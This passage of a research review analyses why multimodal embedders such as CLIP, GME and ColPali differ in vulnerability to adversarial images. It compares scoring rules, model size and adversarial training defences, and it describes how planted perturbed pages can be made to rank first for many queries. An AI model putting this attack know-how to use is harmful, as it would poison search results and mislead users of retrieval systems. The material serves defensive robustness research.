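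JPEG compression weakened both attacks. On ImageBind, the highest captioning success fell from 56% to 35% for GapAttack and from 48% to 31% for alignment alone. GapAttack also lost its advantage, as the two attacks were almost equally successful after compression, at 23.2% and 23.4% averaged over five levels of alignment. Neither attack accounted for compression. In the earlier tests on ImageBind, an attack that did account for it recovered most of its success, so these figures don't show that JPEG compression is a dependable defence. Shereen and colleagues leave compression to future work, and its effect on their comparison of CLIP with the newer models is unknown.

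### How to test the hypothesis directly

The simulated attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif ran on text retrievers would be a first step that needs little compute. A researcher would average the embeddings of the training queries, add the result to the index as if it belonged to a page, and count the held-out queries for which it ranks first. If the average nearly always ranks first in CLIP and almost never in GME, the arrangement of the embeddings probably explains much of the difference. If it also ranks first in GME, the arrangement can't be what protects that model. The average isn't always the best choice, so the researcher should also optimise a vector directly to outscore the right pages. ColPali would need a set of about a thousand vectors, scored with MaxSim, instead of a single vector.

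That experiment would test the arrangement as a whole. To isolate the effect of the gap, a researcher would need models that differ in little else, such as the two versions of CLIP fine-tuned at different temperatures, which have gaps of 0.88 and 0.007. The researcher could run the same universal attack on both versions, with the same pages, queries and budget. Temperature may also change how tightly the queries cluster and how well the model searches, so the researcher would have to measure those effects too.

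The shift that Chowers and colleagues propose avoids much of this problem, because it narrows the gap in a single CLIP model without changing its weights and with little effect on clean rankings. The attack would have to optimise the score computed after the shift. If one image still ranked first for more than 90% of queries, the gap couldn't be the main reason for CLIP's weakness. If the rate fell sharply while recall stayed the same, the gap would be a cause in CLIP, though something else might still explain why GME and ColPali resist the attack.

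## Scoring rule, backbone and training data as explanations

Besides arranging their embeddings differently, GME and ColPali are larger than CLIP, start from a VLM and were trained on document pages. ColPali also uses a different scoring rule, MaxSim. Researchers have isolated the effect of only the scoring rule, by changing it within ColPali. The evidence on the other differences comes from other models and mostly from other kinds of attack.

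### Four scoring rules for ColPali

Shereen and colleagues repeated their universal attack on ColPali with three substitutes for MaxSim, which scores each query token by its best match on the page. The first uses the token's average similarity to all the page's vectors, and the second uses a softmax-weighted average, in which better matches count more. The third takes the cosine between the average query vector and the average page vector. The table shows how often the altered image ranked first, with and without text in the model's input.

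| Scoring rule | Image and text | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |
| Softmax | 15% | 5% |
| Cosine of averaged vectors | 5% | 5% |

They conclude that MaxSim is partly but not wholly responsible for ColPali's robustness.

All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that they come from one altered image and the 20 held-out questions. If so, the largest difference is five questions under one rule and none under the other. If both rules were tested on the same questions, their outcomes differed on five, all in the same direction. Five differences would all go the same way one time in 16 if the rules were equally vulnerable. The softmax and the cosine differ by at most two questions, so their order is weak evidence that one is more vulnerable than the other.

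The comparison with CLIP is better supported. Attacks on ColPali without MaxSim succeeded 5 times in 20, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 49% for the true rate, while CLIP's 18 in 20 gave 68% to 99%. ColPali without MaxSim is therefore still much harder to attack than CLIP, so something other than MaxSim must account for most of the gap.

Even the 25% may not measure what MaxSim contributes. ColPali's developers trained it for MaxSim, and Shereen and colleagues don't report how well it finds the right page under the other rules. Averaging probably works badly, because one perfectly matching patch adds only about 0.001 to an average over 1,031 vectors. *EigenLI* (S, Basu and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressing multi-vector embeddings, reports that a related rule, which adds up the squared similarities between all query and document vectors, performs poorly compared with MaxSim. If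 average scoring gives the right pages only a small lead, the altered image needs a smaller increase in score to outrank them.

It is also unclear what changed in the experiment, because Shereen and colleagues describe the four rules both as the retrieval metric and as losses. Their conclusion fits better if they changed the retrieval metric. But if they changed only the attacker's loss and still ranked pages by MaxSim, the 25% would mean that an attacker using a smoother loss can find images that fool the real ColPali, and the zero in the main test would be partly due to a weak attack.

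### Why average scoring may be easier to exploit than the cosine

Averaging and the cosine of averages look similar, but only one of them rewards an attacker for making the page's vectors alike. Let $\bar q$ be the mean of the *m* query vectors and $\bar d$ the mean of the *n* page vectors. The average score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_i\cdot d_j=m\,\bar q\cdot\bar d=m\,\lVert\bar q\rVert\,\lVert\bar d\rVert\cos(\bar q,\bar d)$$

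For a given query, *m* and $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ are the same for every page, so the ranking depends on the cosine multiplied by the length of the mean page vector. As with the average of many queries earlier, that length is about $\sqrt{r}$, where *r* is now the average cosine between two different vectors of the page. The length is 1 when all the vectors point the same way, and small when they point in many directions and largely cancel.

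Suppose the right page has *r* = 0.25, so the mean of its vectors has length 0.5, and that this mean has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean query vector. Leaving out common factors, the page scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. An attacker who aligns another page's vectors until their mean has length 0.9 needs a cosine of only 0.4 to score 0.36 and rank above the right page. The extra length raises the attacked page's score for every query with which it has a positive cosine, as a universal attack requires. The cosine rule divides by the length, so under that rule the right page would rank first, with 0.6 against 0.4.

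This would explain why the attack did better against the average (25%) than against the cosine (5%), but it is an inference from the formulas. Shereen and colleagues don't report the lengths of the mean vectors, and a difference of four questions in 20 could easily be chance.

### Whether many vectors help the defender or the attacker

A page that answers a question tends to match nearly all of the question's tokens, which gives it a high MaxSim total. An altered page has to match nearly all the tokens of every question, including the rare words that distinguish one question from another.

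If the right page for a ten-token question matches every token at 0.8, its total score is 8.0. An altered page might match six common tokens, such as "what" and "the", at 0.9 and the four distinctive tokens at 0.5, for a total of 7.4, which ranks it below the right page. To rank above it, the altered page would need more than 0.65 on each distinctive token, and the distinctive tokens differ from one question to the next.

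The opposite argument is that a thousand vectors give the attacker a thousand chances. Suppose two questions have two tokens each and all four token vectors are at right angles. A page with one vector for each token gets the maximum score for both questions, but a single vector can't have a cosine above 0.71 with both questions' average token vectors at once. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) finds that multi-vector models are more expressive in general, and that on its own benchmark they outperform single-vector models by a factor of two to ten without task-specific training. This extra expressiveness can raise the right page's score, but an attacker can also use it.

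An attacker still can't make a page match everything without knowing roughly which tokens will occur. ColPali's vectors have 128 components, and in that many dimensions the best of 1,031 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.3 with a typical token vector. S and colleagues also find that the vectors of an ordinary document lie close to a small number of directions. A universal page would probably have to spread its vectors over many more directions, which may be hard to do with small pixel changes.

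Attacks on text retrievers offer some support for both arguments. Longer adversarial passages, which have more vectors, worked better against the multi-vector retriever ColBERT. Zhong and colleagues found no benefit from going beyond 20 tokens against a single-vector version of Contriever. But their attack succeeded far less often against ColBERT than against this version of Contriever, although both models were trained on the same search data.

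MaxSim can't fully explain why the newer embedders resist universal attacks. GME represents a page as one vector and scores it by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, yet it never ranked the universal image first.

### What GME and ColPali have in common

If one cause explains both models' resistance, it should be something that separates both from CLIP. The table lists the candidates.

| | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
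|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 billion | 2.2 billion | 3 billion |
| Page resolution | 224 × 224 | varies with the page | 448 × 448 |
| Starting model | none | Qwen2-VL | PaliGemma |
| Training on document pages | no | yes | yes |
| Vectors per page | 1 | 1 | 1,031 |
| Score | cosine | cosine | MaxSim |

CLIP differs from both GME and ColPali in each of the first four rows, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains their resistance to attacks. GME and ColPali may also resist for different reasons.

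### Model size and the amount of training data

Larger models are more robust to visible changes to images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and PaliGemma, on images with masks, noise, changed objects and artistic styles. They measured how often a model misclassified an image that it had previously classified correctly. This rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training images. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects partly overlap.

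GME has 5.5 times as many parameters as CLIP, so the trend would predict a difference of about 10 points, while the difference in the universal attack was 90 or more. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Zimmerli and colleagues used neither gradients nor a pixel budget. Their results are still evidence against the idea that contrastive training makes models unusually fragile in general. Contrastive models had an average rate of 27.9%, compared with 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones.

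Most CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would predict, and the smallest did especially badly. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of image-text pairs collected from the web is the cause. But two large SigLIP models, also trained on web data, came close to the best model in the study, so the source of the data can't be the only reason.

White-box attacks provide much less evidence that model size and training data explain robustness. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares image encoders inside a VLM and finds that a large one, pre-trained on an expanded version of ImageNet, had minimal resistance. A smaller encoder with adversarial training did better. In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) saw no apparent relationship between size and robustness in four older models that process an image and a text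 together. However, those models aren't embedding models, and the attack changed words as well as images.

Shereen and colleagues report "very similar vulnerability" for models with 256 million to 4 billion parameters, and expect their attacks to work on larger ones. The quoted phrase probably describes mainly the models that write the answers. It can't refer to the universal attack on embedders, because CLIP and GME responded very differently to that attack.

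Large contrastive encoders are a better test of size because they share CLIP's design. Under the pattern that Huang and colleagues built from a pool of 64 encoders, nine other encoders lost an average of 97.8% of their accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Since no encoder can lose more than 100%, even the most resistant must have lost at least 80%. The nine include EVA-CLIP and MetaCLIP models with more parameters than GME. Size alone evidently didn't protect them, at least against an attack that had a budget of 12/255 and only had to cause errors.

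### CLIP compared with SigLIP and OpenCLIP

Attacking both CLIP and SigLIP could show whether CLIP's loss explains its vulnerability. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, ran the same targeted attack on small versions of both models. They altered 300 images per model and budget to match the name of a wrong class. They also checked whether a separate classifier ranked that class among its top five of 1,000 for the altered images.

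| Budget | CLIP: cosine with target | SigLIP: cosine with target | CLIP: target in classifier's top five | SigLIP: target in classifier's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

SigLIP's loss has its own scale and bias, so a cosine of 0.28 could be a strong match in that model, and its lower cosines may not mean that it is more robust. Yang and Zhou don't report whether the altered images would have outranked genuine ones. The attack also ran for only 20 steps, and part of its objective was to move the image away from its true class. On CLIP, PGD with 100 steps raised the cosine at the largest perturbation budget from 0.49 to 0.63. Yang and Zhou didn't try this on SigLIP, and they warn that the two models differ in size and training recipe as well as loss.

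For both models, the classifier rarely recognised the target, even when the attack could change each pixel value by a quarter of its range. The attack mostly exploited features that the encoder responds to and the classifier doesn't, and SigLIP's loss didn't prevent this.

The hub experiments by Zhang, Suya and colleagues more closely resemble the universal attack on CLIP, GME and ColPali. OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 version was easier to attack than its transformer version, but the hubs reached the top five for 81.4% to 99.5% of captions across all four contrastive encoders tested. None of the four came close to GME's resistance, although the hubs had twice the pixel budget of the universal attack. The four encoders did not include SigLIP or EVA-CLIP.

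### Image resolution

Higher resolution gives the attacker more pixel values to change, but it also lets the embedder read the right page and score it higher. If the second effect is stronger, higher resolution protects a model by improving its search.

None of the attacks varied resolution while keeping the model fixed. A simple test would shrink every page to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarge it again before ColPali processes it, and compute the attack's gradients through both steps. The model would then receive no more detail than CLIP does. If the universal image still failed, ColPali's ability to read small print couldn't explain its robustness.

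### The VLM backbone

Placing a language model after the image encoder doesn't by itself stop an attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, a VLM that uses CLIP's image encoder. Depending on the attack, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 121.3 to between 1.6 and 12.9, and its score on questions that require outside knowledge fell from 56.3 to between 0 and 11.7. The attack described earlier on PaliGemma, ColPali's starting model, had a similar effect on captions.

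These attacks only had to make the output wrong, and GME and ColPali were trained further as embedders. The VLM results therefore rule out general immunity but don't show whether the backbone helps against universal attacks.

The version of DSE that was attacked has the same backbone as GME, and the universal attack on it partly succeeded. The backbone therefore doesn't make such an attack impossible. However, the attack had no limit on pixel changes, so the result doesn't show how DSE would do under a limit of 8/255.

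### Document training and hard negatives

Training for search should widen the gap in score between the right page and wrong ones, and a planted page has to overcome that gap. The clearest support comes from text retrieval, where Zhong and colleagues attacked Contriever on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. One planted passage succeeded for 75.2% of the questions before the model was fine-tuned on search data and 2.4% after. With 50 passages, the rate fell less, from 98.6% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning therefore protected much better against a single passage that has to match every question than against many passages that each need to match only some. Similarly, GME resists universal images better than targeted ones.

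In the *HV-Attack* experiments, fine-tuning a CLIP retriever protected it less against the stronger attack. That attack had a different goal and CLIP already had a different kind of training, so the effect may not be the same size for images as for text.

GME's training also included hard negatives, which are highly ranked wrong answers. These might teach it to reject pages that only look relevant, but an adversarial page is unlike any ordinary wrong answer. The text results show no consistent benefit. ANCE, a text retriever whose training relies on hard negatives, was easier to attack than two versions of DPR on questions from Google users, but slightly harder on MS MARCO (11.6% with 50 passages, against 13.9% and 16.3%). The three retrievers also differ in their training data.

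An experiment on CLIP could separate the effect of document training from the effects of model size and backbone. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on document pages with random negatives and another with hard negatives, then run the universal attack on both copies and the original. Ma and colleagues have already shown that CLIP can be fine-tuned for slides. If the attack's success rate fell close to zero after fine-tuning, this kind of resistance would not require a VLM or a larger model.

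## Adversarial training as a test of what makes an encoder robust

CLIP, GME and ColPali differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one is more robust than another. Adversarial fine-tuning avoids most of this difficulty. Researchers train one encoder further on perturbed images and compare it with the original. The architecture, size, resolution and scoring rule stay the same, and the text encoder usually does too, so any difference in robustness must come from the further training.

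Further training might improve robustness simply by adapting the model to the data, even if the training images are not perturbed. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning. Under a 100-step PGD attack, CLIP classified 0.8% of ImageNet images correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised this to 3.9%, while two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 41.5% and 46.6%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 9.3% to 63.9%, but on CIFAR-100 the increase was only from 4.6% to 6.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning may work only when there are few classes and training can separate their scores widely.

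### TeCoA and FARE

Later work builds on TeCoA, a method from 2023 that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labelled ImageNet photographs. For each image, PGD looks for the perturbation that does most to make the encoder choose a wrong class, and training then updates the encoder to classify the perturbed image correctly. If *f* is the image encoder, *g* the text encoder, *y* the text for the image's class and *t* CLIP's scale, the loss for an image *x* is

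$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{t\cos(f(x'),\,g(y))}}{\sum_k e^{t\cos(f(x'),\,g(y_k))}}$$

where the sum runs over the texts for all the ImageNet classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. Training considers only the ImageNet class texts, so it can distort how images match every other text. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which many VLMs use.

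Their own method, FARE, needs neither texts nor labels. It pulls the embedding of the perturbed image towards the embedding that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x')-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

If the perturbation budget were zero, FARE's loss would be zero from the start and training would change nothing. The encoder changes only because of the perturbations, so FARE isolates their effect unusually well.

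Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a bound that links the distance between embeddings to cosine similarity. For any text *y*,

$$\big|\cos(f(x'),g(y))-\cos(f_0(x),g(y))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert f(x')-f_0(x)\rVert}{\max\{\lVert f(x')\rVert,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert\}}$$

If both embeddings have length 1, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the cosine can change by at most the distance between them. This bound holds for every text, so if an encoder's FARE loss were small enough, no permitted perturbation could raise an image's score much for any query. The encoder would therefore resist both universal and targeted attacks.

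The loss doesn't get that small in practice. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) measured an average squared distance of 0.194 for FARE under attack, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. At that distance, the cosine with some text could change by up to 0.44. An unrelated image with a cosine of 0.2 to a query could in principle reach 0.60, about twice the average for genuine matches in the hub experiments. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee safety, so the evidence for FARE has to come from attacks.

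Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
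| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points and TeCoA lowers it by 13 to 19, but accuracy at 2/255 rises from zero to more than 40%. CLIP's size and architecture therefore don't make it this fragile. The arrangement of its text embeddings doesn't either, because FARE leaves the text encoder unchanged.

### LORE, TRAG and the direction of movement

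Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, keep FARE's loss but limit how far the embeddings of clean images may drift:

$$\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

A small second network learns how strictly to enforce this limit for each image. With a small version of CLIP and a training budget of 4/255, LORE was more accurate than FARE both on clean images (50.2% compared with 44.7%) and under attack at 4/255 (22.5% compared with 18.2%). Its clean accuracy was still about 14 points below the original model's 64.0%.

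FARE treats movement in every direction as equally harmful. Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, adds a penalty to a classification loss like TeCoA's, and this penalty depends on direction. If Δ is the difference between the new and original embeddings, both of length 1, the penalty is

$$\Delta^{\top}M_x\,\Delta$$

The matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to directions in which text embeddings move when their input changes slightly. Cui and colleagues compute these directions from the names of the ImageNet classes and give the most weight to names that match the image. If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, the penalty would equal FARE's loss for embeddings of length 1.

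The next table shows how clean accuracy falls as the budget rises, when training and testing use the same budget. The results are for a small CLIP on 16 datasets, which scores 65.6% without fine-tuning or an attack.

| Budget | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | TRAG, clean | TRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 61.9% | 38.7% | 63.7% | 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 57.1% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 4/255 | 47.7% | 17.9% | 54.6% | 22.2% |

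TRAG has a slight advantage here because it trains on ImageNet labels and ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets. Without ImageNet, its lead at 2/255 is 1.7 points on clean images and 5.0 under attack.

Under attack, TRAG's embeddings are further from the original ones than FARE's are, with an average squared distance of 0.271 compared with 0.194. Even so, TRAG preserves 46.3% of the original model's correct predictions, while FARE preserves 39.7%. An encoder can therefore be more robust even if its embeddings move more, as long as the movement does little to change which text matches best.

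Accuracy scores under attack can't be compared directly across studies. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, FARE keeps 49.1% accuracy in Cui and colleagues' tests, which use 20 attack steps, and 41.2% in Khodabandeh and colleagues' tests, which use 100. The shorter attack probably accounts for part of the difference, though the two groups also trained their FARE models separately.

### Adversarial training at larger scale

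ImageNet is a narrow basis for training a general-purpose encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, includes the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on image-text pairs from the web. AdvXL-H is AdvXLCLIP-H after further adversarial training on ImageNet. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones.

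The researchers built a version of LLaVA around each encoder. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The attacked scores come from the study's strongest attack, at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
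| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder. It scores one point lower than CLIP on clean captions and four points lower on TextVQA, but far higher than FARE under attack. Robustness therefore does not require a fixed loss of clean accuracy. Much of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, since the extra ImageNet stage cut TextVQA accuracy from 42.3% to 21.0% in the largest encoders. However, AdvXLCLIP-L and CLIP also learned from different data, so comparing them is less controlled than comparing FARE with CLIP.

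The study also found that adversarial training of the language model can't make up for a fragile image encoder. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this training reduced the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered them by 4.0 and 2.5 points on clean images. Updating the image encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

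A direct measurement supports the view that the image encoder matters most and that a large language model doesn't by itself make a system robust. After an attack on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the image features passed to the language model had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with those of the clean image. With both a robust encoder and adversarial training, the average was about 0.95.

### Text, sound and other inputs

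Making one of CLIP's encoders robust doesn't make the other robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder, using changed characters instead of changed pixels. Its method, LEAF, tries a space at up to 50 random positions in a text, picks the position where the space changes the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there.

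| Adversarially trained encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | News topics, clean | News topics, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

In a search of COCO photographs, changing two characters in each query cut the ordinary model's recall at 1 from 49.1% to 30.7%. With both encoders adversarially trained, recall fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. This training helps against altered queries, but LEAF offers no protection against someone who plants an image and leaves the queries unchanged.

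*RLBind* extends FARE to LanguageBind's encoders for images, sound, thermal images and video. A second stage uses class labels to make clean and attacked inputs match the class texts in the same way. For the version trained at 4/255, the results were:

| Input | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked at 4/255, before | Attacked at 4/255, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.1% | 77.4% | 2.8% | 33.0% |
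| Sound | 94.8% | 92.5% | 14.3% | 18.0% |
| Video | 42.7% | 51.6% | 0.1% | 32.6% |
| Thermal images | 81.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 85.0% |

The second stage trained on labelled examples from the datasets used for testing, so the rise in clean accuracy doesn't mean that the trade-off has disappeared. The test sets also differ, and those used after the second stage have at most ten examples per class. The thermal result would fit 17 correct answers out of 20, and that score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 62% to 97%.

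### Gains from training compared with differences between ordinary embedders

Cui and colleagues provide the best comparison because they ran the same retrieval test on three models before and after adversarial training. They fine-tuned CLIP, CoCa and SigLIP on CC3M, a set of image-text pairs from the web, then attacked the images at 2/255. The table gives recall at 1 with COCO captions as queries.

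| Adversarial training | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | CoCa, clean | CoCa, attacked | SigLIP, clean | SigLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 1.9% | 46.3% | 0.2% |
| TeCoA | 28.0% | 15.1% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| FARE | 31.3% | 17.4% | 40.9% | 25.8% | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| TRAG | 35.8% | 21.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 26.9% |

Under attack, the three ordinary models differ by less than 2 points, while adversarial training adds 15 to 27 points. On clean images, SigLIP's recall in finding the right photograph is 13 points higher than CLIP's, but SigLIP is almost no more robust. Neither SigLIP's different loss nor the CoCa model's larger size improves robustness much. CLIP's clean recall even rises with TRAG, probably because of the extra image-text pairs.

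The gap between CLIP and GME in the direct comparison looks larger than these gains, at 20 to 40 points for one query and at least 90 for all queries. But those attacks had a budget of 8/255 and planted one unrelated page among genuine ones, while the COCO test damages the genuine images. A model can therefore do badly on the COCO test and still be hard to fool with a planted image.

Nobody appears to have run a test like the COCO one on GME or ColPali. GME's recall would probably fall sharply, because a perturbation of 8/255 was enough to move an unrelated page to first place in most one-query attacks. GME's embeddings therefore move a long way under attack. Adversarial training makes this kind of harmful movement harder to cause. GME's resistance to universal attacks seems to come from something else, such as the arrangement of its query and page embeddings.

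### Whether the protection extends to planted images

Robustness learned from classification carries over to other tasks to varying degrees. When Cui and colleagues put ImageNet-trained encoders into LLaVA and attacked at 2/255, the caption score was 70.1 with FARE and 40.4 with TeCoA, although the two encoders were only 5 points apart in classification. TeCoA is trained to preserve the distinctions between ImageNet classes, but captions and search queries depend on many other distinctions. The COCO retrieval results come from models trained on image-text pairs, so they don't show how well an ImageNet-trained encoder would do in search.

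The test closest to a targeted search attack is trying to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. At 4/255, LLaVA wrote the sentence in all 150 cases with ordinary CLIP and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. But at 8/255, the budget used to compare CLIP, GME and ColPali, targeted attacks on the FARE version largely succeeded in the June 2026 study, while the AdvXLCLIP-L version still resisted them.

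Schlarmann and colleagues also found this attack much less successful with only 500 steps. The attacks on GME and ColPali ran for 250 or 500 steps. The two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable, because making a model write an exact sentence is harder than achieving a first-place ranking, but this result is another reason to rerun the GME and ColPali attacks for longer.

There is less evidence on universal attacks. Huang and colleagues tested their universal patterns, which damage any image, on adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Visible patches worked better than perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, and so did perturbations with a limit on the overall size of the change. Adversarial training thus seems to protect best against the kind of change used in training. An attacker who plants a page can choose another kind, such as a patch or a noisy margin.

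No study seems to have built a single image to match every query in an adversarially trained encoder. FARE would be ideal for this because it leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so the queries would be as tightly clustered as before. If the attack worked on CLIP but failed on the FARE version, that would show that tight clustering alone doesn't make an encoder vulnerable. A budget of 4/255 would be better than 8/255, provided the attack still works on ordinary CLIP. In Khodabandeh and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 kept 19.0% accuracy at that budget and only 2.2% at 8/255.

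### The cost of training a document embedder this way

No one appears to have published an adversarially trained embedder that is built from a VLM or made for documents. The closest work is *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), which finds that robustness and clean accuracy depend partly on different layers of an adversarially fine-tuned model. It uses this finding in a lightweight method, R-Adapt, which it extends to LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Some recent embedders are also built from Qwen3-VL, but the versions in this study generate text.

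FARE's loss would be easy to adapt to ColPali, since it needs no queries or relevance labels. The bound carries over too. If an attack moves none of the page's vectors by more than δ, each query token's best match changes by at most δ, so for a query with *m* tokens

$$\big|\text{MaxSim}(q,d')-\text{MaxSim}(q,d)\big|\le m\,\delta$$

Adversarially training ColPali would take much more computation than adversarially training CLIP, though it is still feasible. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the model to every training update. Cui and colleagues' FARE run on a small CLIP took three hours on two RTX 3090 GPUs. The model's image encoder has about 88 million parameters and splits an image into 49 patches. The corresponding figures for ColPali are 3 billion and 1,030, according to *Vector embedding of multi-modal texts* (2025). Computation grows roughly with the number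 of parameters times the number of patches, so each page would take about 700 times as much as an image does with the small CLIP.

*Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey of document search, describes a synthetic training set of about 239,000 pairs of queries and pages. One pass over that many pairs would take about 200 hours at the same speed, on cards with enough memory. A well-funded lab could afford this, but comparing several budgets and settings would multiply the cost.

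Losing the ability to read small print may be a bigger obstacle. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) finds that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to fine variations in pixels, and small letters consist of such variations. In the LLaVA tests, switching from CLIP to FARE lowered the clean caption score by 10% and the TextVQA score by 28%. Training on document pages instead of ImageNet photographs might reduce the loss.

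The AdvXLCLIP results suggest that an encoder can become robust and still read text well, but only with adversarial training on a very large scale. Using such an encoder in ColPali would mean retraining the VLM around it and then the embedder. For VLMs, Schlarmann and colleagues propose the less demanding option of applying FARE after all other training has finished. No one has tested whether this would preserve ColPali's thousand or so vectors per page well enough for search.
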